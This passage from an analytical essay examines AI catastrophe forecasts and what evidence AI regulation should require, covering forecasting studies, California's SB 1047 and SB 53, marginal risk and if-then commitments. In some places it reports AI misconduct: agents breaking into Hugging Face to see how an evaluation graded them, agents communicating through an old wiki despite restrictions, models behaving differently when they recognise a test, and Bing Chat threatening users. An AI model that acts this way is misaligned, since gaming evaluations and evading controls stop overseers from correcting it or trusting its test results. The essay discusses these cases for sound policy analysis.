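Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. For a cost-benefit calculation, however, the ministry needs the average, because expected loss is proportional to the probability. That average depends almost entirely on the 10% figure.

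They also advise anyone who insists on using the tournament's estimates to prefer the superforecasters'. Later results have weakened that advice. On the 38 of 172 questions with known answers by 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI, but this doesn't support the experts' estimates of extinction risk, because forecasters' short-range accuracy was unrelated to their long-term estimates.

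### What has changed since the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people in April and May 2023, and reported the outcome in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. (Lohn used this study to show how belief and plausibility can explain a disagreement.) Eleven were worried experts and eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

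Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. Both gave a probability of about 90% that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group reasoned from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

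The participants also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even that answer would probably close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said theoretical arguments hadn't persuaded them, but demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates.

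The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for its most recent estimates. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
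| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are not comparable with the tournament's medians for extinction, which would be a much worse outcome. But the tournament also asked about an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100, without specifying the pace of progress, and its AI experts gave a median of 12%. The expert median has therefore not risen after four years of surprisingly fast progress, though the two panels had different members.

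Forecasters disagree less about smaller disasters. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. A regulator who wants to prevent accidents in power grids or hospitals doesn't need to settle the argument about extinction first.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there was little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about existential risk from AI. That is less true now, at least for beliefs about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same superforecasters and experts more than once to rate the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The superforecasters'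 average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

AI systems have also begun to do things that sceptics had wanted to see demonstrated. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of agents at OpenAI gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. These incidents are evidence that AI agents can get around their developers' controls, and analysts can count such cases. But no escape has led to mass deaths, so analysts can't use these cases to estimate how often one would.

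The panel's risk estimate for 2030 is about 12 times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, while its estimate for 2100 is five times as high. The two groups in 2023 disagreed mostly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, and benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement.

### Whom does a government have to convince?

The last step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a liberal state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Political philosophers call this requirement public justification. John Rawls defended a well-known version, though he applied it mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, not to every regulation.

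Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The ban would hurt the developers and companies that rely on such models. They could fairly ask why they should give the models up, and "experts feel that the risk is 10%" is a poor answer if the experts can't show where the number came from.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions. Supporters of a ban must defend their estimates, including against the suspicion that they are too high, while opponents don't have to prove that the risk is low. The rule applies to anyone who wants to restrict others, whether their estimate is high or low. A government that wanted to force every school to use an AI tutor because the risk was small would have to defend its low estimate.

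That is a reasonable demand to make of a ban. But the people an AI disaster would kill have not agreed to a low estimate either, and they could ask the government to justify leaving them exposed. Whether it owes them an equally good justification depends on whether coercing people is worse than failing to protect them, and reasonable people disagree about that too.

Governments also regularly restrict people on the basis of contested estimates. They agreed to halve CFC use while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and they set limits on dioxin without knowing whether there was a safe dose. If any reasonable doubt about a number were enough to block a rule, few environmental rules would survive. In both cases, however, officials had laboratory evidence of how the harm might happen. Supporters of AI restrictions have some evidence of this kind for the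 early steps toward a catastrophe, but very little for the last ones.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal case for regulating AI without conclusive evidence. It relies on Sunstein's principle for catastrophic dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities. A principle that a government adopts in advance and applies to every industry is easier to defend in public than one expert's intuition. But the principle doesn't settle how much freedom people should give up, just as it didn't for the plastic-eating microbe.

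### The case for using numbers anyway

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay noticed that it ends with a forecast that restricting AI development, besides being unnecessary, is likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know whether a policy would raise or lower it. Their confidence comes from their own model of AI, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, without becoming anything like a separate species.

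They could withdraw the claim about restrictions and keep the rest of the argument, since a critic can find a case unproven without proving the opposite. But if they want governments to reject restrictions because restrictions are dangerous, they need evidence of that danger too. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) added a condition to the model in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calling it correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Officials still have to judge how likely such a discontinuity is, and that judgment is also a forecast.

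Defenders of forecasting argue that officials who refuse to name a probability still act on one. Suppose a catastrophe would cost €100 trillion. A €1 billion testing programme that removed 1% of the risk would be worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.1%. A €1 trillion pause in AI development that removed 10% of the risk would be worth its cost if the probability were above 10%. A minister who rejects the testing programme as too expensive is therefore acting as if the probability were below 0.1%. The sceptics' 2023 estimate of 0.12% is just high enough to justify the programme, while the worried group's 20% would justify the pause as well.

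The 1% and 10% effectiveness figures are invented, and estimates of the probability of catastrophe contain no information about effectiveness. A forecaster might also give a low estimate because they expect strict regulation, and a minister who cited that estimate as a reason not to regulate would be misusing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid choosing a probability by adopting policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This works if such policies are enough, but they may not be if the risk is really 20%. Officials also can't tell whether a policy suits the whole range until someone has set the range's limits.

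Stating a probability can make people more accountable than using a vague word such as "negligible". Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook techno-optimistic because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for an estimate about a thousand times lower, and they take her remark as a sign that officials misread such numbers. The remark is at least as good an argument for stating them, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have discovered how differently she and her critics used the word. But a stated number can still be unreliable, and nobody will be able to score a forecast for 2100 in time to hold its author responsible.

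A government might also justify a measure by pointing to wide agreement that the risk is not negligible, without endorsing any estimate. The treaty proposal claims such a consensus, and the 2023 study offers some support for it, since even many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. Citizens could accept this reason without deciding between 0.12% and 20%.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who agree have mostly read the same arguments, and a quarter of the tournament's superforecasters put the risk close to zero. The agreement can still support the testing programme, which costs little and is justified even at a low probability of catastrophe, but it can't support the pause, which requires a probability above 10%. People can accept that the risk is not negligible and still think it is lower than that.

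## Should AI rules meet the ordinary standard of evidence?

Officials who accept that the risk from AI is not negligible still have to decide how much evidence to demand before imposing a rule. Evidence about AI's effects accumulates slowly, while the systems change from month to month. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma in the second *International AI Safety Report*, part of a series that governments began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers.

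The evidence is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for dangers from abilities that AI may have later, it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They make no policy recommendations, so they don't say how much evidence is enough. Other industries don't share a single standard of evidence, so the common answer that AI rules should meet the same standard as rules for anything else doesn't settle the question.

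### What regulators ordinarily ask for

| Decision | Who has to show what | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a new drug in the United States | The company must show that the drug is safe and effective | Controlled trials in patients |
| Giving an experimental drug to its first volunteers | The company must show that the risks are reasonable, and the regulator has 30 days to object | Laboratory and animal studies |
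| Removing a food supplement from American shops | The regulator must show that the supplement is unsafe | Injury reports and product tests |
| Selling a chemical in the European Union | The maker must register safety data, with more data for larger quantities | Toxicity tests |
| Banning a chemical under the US law of 1976 | The regulator had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy | Health studies and comparisons of costs |
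| Running a nuclear reactor in the United States | The operator must show that the public has adequate protection | Engineering analysis and failure rates of parts |

The burden of proof matters most when nobody has done the studies. A drug must be tested before it can be sold, but a supplement can stay on sale without testing. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years building its case before it banned most asbestos products in 1989. A court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that a milder rule would be inadequate. In 2016, Congress removed the requirement that the agency choose the least burdensome remedy.

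Of these examples, nuclear regulation is the most similar to regulating against AI catastrophe, because there have been too few meltdowns to give a reliable frequency. Engineers estimate the frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. But an AI model has no parts with known failure rates, and Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

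Someone who wants AI to meet "the ordinary standard" therefore has to say whether a new model should be treated like a drug, which the developer needs evidence to sell, or like a food supplement, which the government needs evidence to interfere with.

### Waiting for evidence of marginal risk

A Californian bill, SB 1047, brought the argument over standards to prominence in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Californian congresswoman Zoe Lofgren objected, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The bill also tied companies' liability to testing standards that did not yet exist. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress opposed it,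 and a letter quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) described the methods for understanding AI's risks as "still in their infancy".

The complaint about missing tests is valid even if the danger is real, because a company can't reliably comply with a duty to measure something nobody knows how to measure.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but insisted that its rules rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also criticised the bill for covering only the most expensive models, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

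Martin Casado, an investor whose firm Andreessen Horowitz has money in AI companies, argued for a stricter test in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He wrote that governments should keep their existing rules for computer systems until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of earlier technology. He pointed out that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats.

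Marginal risk is the right quantity for judging what a rule would achieve. Suppose criminals use AI in 100 frauds, and could have carried out 98 of them with older tools. Taking the AI away would prevent only two frauds, so officials who counted all 100 would greatly overestimate the benefit.

The GPT-2 example is weaker, because the harmlessness of an early model is little evidence about models with abilities it lacked. Some of the evidence Casado asked for now exists. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers use AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This last case is more ambiguous, because the companies had not established that the models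 would provide such help.

The choice of baseline can also hide a danger. According to Bengio and colleagues, some companies compare a new model with existing AI models and other technologies. Suppose ten companies sell models that would each give an attacker the same help. If one company withdrew its model, an attacker could get the same help from another, so each company can say that its marginal risk is zero, even if the ten models together have made an attack much more likely. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* calls the concept of marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. That is too harsh, because a regulator can compare all ten models with the tools people had before AI.

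### More evidence for larger commitments

In the week of the veto, 17 researchers, including Narayanan, proposed a less absolute rule. They argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. The evidential threshold (the strength of evidence a decision-maker demands before acting) would then be higher for measures that are more costly, restrictive or hard to undo. They worried that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

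Drug regulation already works roughly like this. A company needs much less evidence to give a drug to 20 volunteers than to sell it to millions of patients, because doctors can watch the volunteers closely and stop the trial.

The threshold formula also supports such a rule. Both groups in the 2023 study gave estimates high enough to justify the €1 billion testing programme. To justify the €1 trillion pause, officials would need evidence strong enough to rule out the low estimates. So when a forecast is underdetermined, officials would usually need more evidence for large commitments, even if they applied no special caution to them.

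Bommasani and colleagues wanted more transparency from developers, tests for dangerous abilities, and reports of harm after release. They also proposed a blueprint with triggers like those on the Thames, which would match possible conditions, such as a specific ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether AI will ever be able to help design a weapon could still agree on what to do if it can.

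The group didn't say what would meet its high standard of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that the group's milestones are so vague that existing work arguably meets some of them. One milestone was a taxonomy of AI risks, and researchers had already published a large one. If nobody states the threshold beforehand, opponents of a rule can keep asking for more evidence.

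Casper and colleagues also point out that the article did not disclose five of the 17 researchers' ties to companies, including a senior post at Meta. Readers should know about such ties, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. A more direct objection is that the researchers graded the commitments governments make, though companies make them too. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't take it back, and a government that does nothing lets the developer make that commitment on whatever evidence the developer thinks is sufficient.

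### Missing evidence as a reason to act

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which governs what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a labelling rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing information.

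They list 15 such measures for AI. Governments could require developers to register their largest models, assess the risks, let outsiders check the assessments, report serious incidents, and document how they would shut a model down. Governments could also protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study the risks. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

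Without such rules, companies have a reason not to look for danger or write it down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design fault may create evidence for a future lawsuit. They also cite Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the causes, so other developers could not learn from them.

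The most controversial part of their case is a comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three statements that call for more evidence before action and invite readers to guess the source of each. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the 2024 letter against SB 1047. With tobacco and fossil fuels, industry used doubt to delay rules until long after people needed them.

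One objection to this comparison is that it presumes the risk from AI is real. The demands for proof about tobacco and oil look cynical because we now know that smoking kills and that carbon dioxide warms the planet. But a company with a harmless product would ask for proof too. If makers of dangerous and harmless products both do so 90% of the time, the request is no evidence of whether a product is dangerous. Choosing tobacco and oil also repeats the selection bias in the European Environment Agency's collection of early warnings. Saccharin was also suspected of being dangerous, and its defenders were right to ask for better evidence.

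AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* notes that some leading figures in AI publicise its risks, which is another difference from the tobacco industry. But researchers may depend on the industry they study. The article cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them.

The comparison with tobacco and oil companies supports compulsory disclosure even if AI turns out to be safe. Those companies knew things about their products that the public did not, and a rule requiring them to open their files would have been useful whatever the files contained. If cigarettes had been harmless, disclosure would have helped to show it. The comparison does not by itself support a ban.

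Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden of gathering evidence. They call the downside of registering a model practically negligible. That seems fair for filling in a form, but an outside assessment of a large model takes staff and access to company secrets. Some critics also fear that disclosure will lead to tighter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that evidence is meant to persuade people, and that disclosure would lead to tighter rules only if the information did so.

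The larger problem is that the reports may not be relevant to what people disagree about. In the 2023 study, even a finding that AI had dangerous abilities would probably not have resolved most of the disagreement. Similarly, a thousand reports of chatbot fraud could improve the rules on fraud but leave the dispute about extinction almost unchanged.

### Restricting AI before there is proof

Some people would put the burden of proof on developers, as drug regulators do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it.

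The best argument for holding AI rules to a lower standard of evidence is that the first conclusive evidence of danger might be a catastrophe. If a drug trial injures its first volunteers, doctors can stop it before anyone else takes the drug. There may be no similarly limited way to test an AI that could escape human control, so waiting for a clear failure could mean acting too late. Supporters can add that nobody would approve a drug just because scientists didn't yet know how to test it.

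SB 1047 was much milder than that. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill as the "bare minimum" and stressed that it had no licensing regime.

Unlike a drug company, which knows what trials to run, an AI developer does not know what would prove its model safe, so requiring that proof today would amount to a ban of unknown length. Supporters might accept such a ban for superintelligence, but they would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for an inspector to recognise a forbidden project. Requiring the same proof for every AI model would stop useful ones, including models that help find new medicines. If researchers can learn how to control powerful systems only by studying them, a broad ban could also delay the evidence needed to lift it.

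Putting the burden of proof on developers does not remove the need to estimate the risk either. The €1 trillion pause is worth its cost only if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. Someone who says developers must prove safety has decided what to do when evidence is missing, but still has to explain why the pause is worth €1 trillion.

### California's second attempt

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should regulate the most capable AI models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that evidence goes beyond harm that has already happened to include theory, simulation, tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with historical cases. They argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

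That example is a little too easy, because physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear energy and AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Simulations also depend on their underlying models, and running two rival models a million times will not show which is right. Widening the definition of evidence prevents officials from ignoring a danger just because it is new, but they still have to judge how good each piece of evidence is.

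The historical cases also have limits. The California Report uses tobacco and oil companies to show why outsiders should check what an industry says about its products, but adds that AI companies may have different motives. It also describes building codes, seat belts and pesticide rules as cases where regulation supported both innovation and public trust.

Evidence had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their subject, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues still described the evidence for the largest dangers as inconclusive, and recommended measures to produce more evidence, such as disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

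Newsom signed a new bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The governor's office described it as a response to the report's recommendations (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says California is the first state with a law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. The table compares the two bills, using an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) from shortly before the vote.

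| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocols, including the ability to shut the whole system down | No prescribed safeguards, but large developers must publish and follow their own safety framework |
| Before release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published report, including risk assessments if the developer is large |
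| Outside checks | Compulsory independent audits | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| After release | Penalties for harm of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | Reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Maximum fine for breaking the disclosure rules | Not a disclosure law | $1 million |

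SB 53 therefore relies mostly on process rules. Its definition of catastrophic risk also uses marginal risk, because it leaves out information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere. Foundation models, the general-purpose models that the law regulates, don't count as such a source, so a company can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. This avoids the problem with the ten companies.

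However, the law has a serious gap as a way of gathering evidence. Legislators narrowed the definition of a critical incident, so that theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone is injured or killed. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls falls into a separate category, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Near misses are often the best evidence about rare disasters because they happen more often. Yet an AI that escaped its developer's control without causing physical harm might never appear in the reports.

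The state will publish summaries of the incidents every year from 2027. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, so the public will depend heavily on what companies choose to examine.

### Is AI a special case?

People who want a lower standard of evidence for AI often argue that it changes too fast for ordinary regulation. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By April, AI had passed three hours on one such measure. If a study takes two years and the law that follows takes three, a danger that arrives in four years will arrive before the law. But officials could draft the law during the study and have it ready in three years, without lowering the standard for bringing it into force.

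Rapid change also makes early rules go out of date. Both Californian bills cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions. Early rules may therefore need frequent revision, which is a better reason to make them easy to amend than to accept weaker evidence for them.

Weaker evidence can justify some measures against mistakes that can't be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. If six months of extra testing would do little harm compared with a mistaken release, a modest probability of danger is enough to require the delay. The same evidence might not justify permanently banning downloadable models, because researchers and small companies benefit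 from them. It also has little bearing on a hosted chatbot, which its owner can quickly switch off.

AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own products, including training data, internal tests and unreleased systems. This is a serious problem, but drug companies also know more than anyone else about their drugs and profit from approval. Drug regulators therefore require trials, inspect records and punish companies that hide results. AI regulators could do the same without agreeing to act on a lower probability of harm. They might also reasonably treat a company's refusal to show its test results as evidence that the results are bad, since a company with good results would usually have less reason to hide them.

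Finally, some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, as some cars have. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in millions of its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and European regulators later added tests on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so questioning staff is less likely to reveal the problem.

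Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, safe models always pass a test, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones. A model that passes then has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave safely during it, that chance rises to 5.8%. A regulator who blocks any model with more than a 3% chance of being dangerous should allow the model in the first case and block it in the second, because the same threshold applies but passing the test is weaker evidence of safety.

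If regulators disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous before it is tested, the test may not settle the disagreement. If half of dangerous models behave safely during the test, a regulator who started at 1% would put the probability of danger after a pass at 0.6%, and one who started at 30% would put it at 19%. Repeating the test won't help if the same models detect it each time. The regulators would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model does in ordinary use. If the model can't be withdrawn once released, they would need that evidence before release.

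## What has been done about AI before the evidence was in?

Governments and companies have made decisions about AI without waiting for conclusive evidence, so it matters which available evidence they can trust. In a RAND study, Sarma and colleagues rated the signals that people commonly use to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work.

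| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the computing power used for training | High | Computing power is necessary for new abilities but doesn't guarantee them |
| Investment in AI | High | Investors can be wrong |
| Forecasts of AGI moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and the forecasters are not a neutral sample |
| Steady gains from larger models and more data | Medium | The pattern may break if methods change |
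| Forecasts of a specific year | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Nobody knows how fast businesses will adopt AI |

The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts when AGI will arrive. The first two mostly show how much companies are putting into AI, not what they will get out of it. The high rating for earlier forecasts seems generous. Surveys, prediction markets and computer models have all moved in the same direction, but the people behind them follow the same news. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead them to make the same errors.

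The low rating for specific years is easier to accept. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of work was 2116. Part of the gap is the time needed to put machines to use, but rewording the question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the study's text under the researchers' direction. The researchers checked every reference and corrected mistakes, including citations of papers that did not exist. They saw no consistent bias in the errors, but watched for blind spots the models might share. The companies that make these models also have an interest in how people see AI's future, which is another reason to compare the study's judgements with other work.

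### Measures for any timeline

Sarma and colleagues separate measures worth taking whenever AGI arrives from measures that depend on an assumed date. The first group includes hiring technical experts into government, learning to test AI systems, tracking their progress, and setting up forums where countries can coordinate. Most of these are ways to gather evidence. Strict safety requirements in the near term are based on the assumption that AGI will come soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs is based on the assumption that it won't. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to state such assumptions openly and revisit them.

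They also match the timing of each policy to the evidence it needs. Security rules should respond to what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline, and help for workers can follow job losses and falling wages. But retraining programmes take years to set up, so a government that waits for job losses before preparing them will help people too late.

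Sarma and colleagues argue that, for security, officials should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because meeting a dangerous ability unprepared would do far more harm than building test facilities too early. This is sound advice for test facilities, but they concede that the same reasoning, applied to every precaution, could justify almost any expense, because nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged.

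They propose concrete triggers for rethinking plans that assume AGI is far off, such as an AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. However, they are wary of tripwires that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagreed about what each milestone meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody could fully anticipate.

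This is realistic, but a trigger that only starts a discussion loses much of the advantage of deciding in advance. The Thames planners knew which defences they would raise next, so if the sea rose faster, they could change the date without debating the whole plan again.

### Preparing for crises that nobody can rank

A government can also plan its response to an AI crisis without first deciding which crisis is most likely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from defence and disaster planning. Suppose an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers today. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether that agency could legally order a shutdown.

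Britain shows why this might help. Influenza topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as they did with Covid-19. The country's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or assessed as less likely than once in 100,000 years. A forecaster who can't estimate a risk's likelihood can't say whether it falls below that threshold.

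Mengesha and colleagues consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats that AI makes worse. For each kind, their method calls for eight scenarios, one for each combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. They then judge whether a given government capability would apply, whether officials could use it in time, how well it would work and what harm it might do.

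The researchers have so far rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. In most cases they judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. Coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that would stop the crisis, coordinating institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing models already in use qualified in 32%. If that pattern survives a larger study, a government that invests only in coordination will not be prepared to stop the crisis.

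Mengesha and colleagues deliberately give no scenario a probability, but the choice of scenarios can still act as a hidden set of weights, as it can in robust decision making. They cite an American list of 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve involved terrorism, and the list led planners to favour capabilities against terrorists. Their use of fixed features makes this kind of bias easier to see, though somebody still has to choose the features.

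### If-then commitments

AI companies have relied mainly on a narrower form of advance planning, the if-then commitment, in which a developer names a dangerous ability and the safeguards that a model with that ability would need. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that help from it. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even keep it, and would probably have to pause development as its models approached that ability.

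By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published policies of this kind, and 16 companies had announced that they would write one. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six abilities that might deserve advance commitments.

These commitments are attractive because people can support them without agreeing on when a dangerous ability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year would expect important safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive would expect to pay for little more than tests. Regulators could also turn the commitments into law after companies had tried them out. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it is relevant because a company that wants to keep building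 until a test shows danger would naturally favour such commitments.

### Why a safety margin is a forecast

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer can't wait until a model clearly has the dangerous ability. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests show that the ability is fairly near. To set the buffer, the developer has to predict how fast its models will improve.

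Suppose the safeguards take six months to build, and a score of 100 on some test marks the dangerous ability. If scores rise by 5 points a month, work must begin at 70. If they rise by 10 points a month, it must begin at 40. Two engineers who expect these different rates will disagree about whether a model that scores 50 has already met the trigger. A trigger at 10 would satisfy both of them, but the developer might then spend heavily protecting models that are nowhere near dangerous.

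The ideal experiment would give novices a model and see whether they could make and release a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers instead use harmless substitutes or ask questions about biology and chemistry, and then have to make another prediction about what the results imply for a real attempt. They may also miss an ability that would appear with different prompts or better tools.

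Mengesha and colleagues describe if-then commitments as a partial escape from prediction, which is about right. Developers can leave open whether an ability will arrive in 2027 or 2050, but they still have to forecast the next few months, decide what their tests mean, and predict whether the safeguards will work. In 2024 Karnofsky called it an open problem to get models to refuse harmful requests reliably without also refusing nearly everything else. He added that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

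### Four decisions in 2026

Four decisions from 2026 show how people have acted, or proposed to act, on uncertain forecasts of AI.

| Decision | Evidence | Cost | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic declares that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research | Faster recent progress, and its own forecasts of future models | Monitoring, security work and reports | Mostly, since it can change its plans |
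| Anthropic delays training its next model | Concerns about security and alignment, but no incident | At least six weeks | Training can start at any time, but the lost weeks are gone |
| The US Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | Hard for outsiders to assess | 19 days without the models | Yes, and the department restored them |
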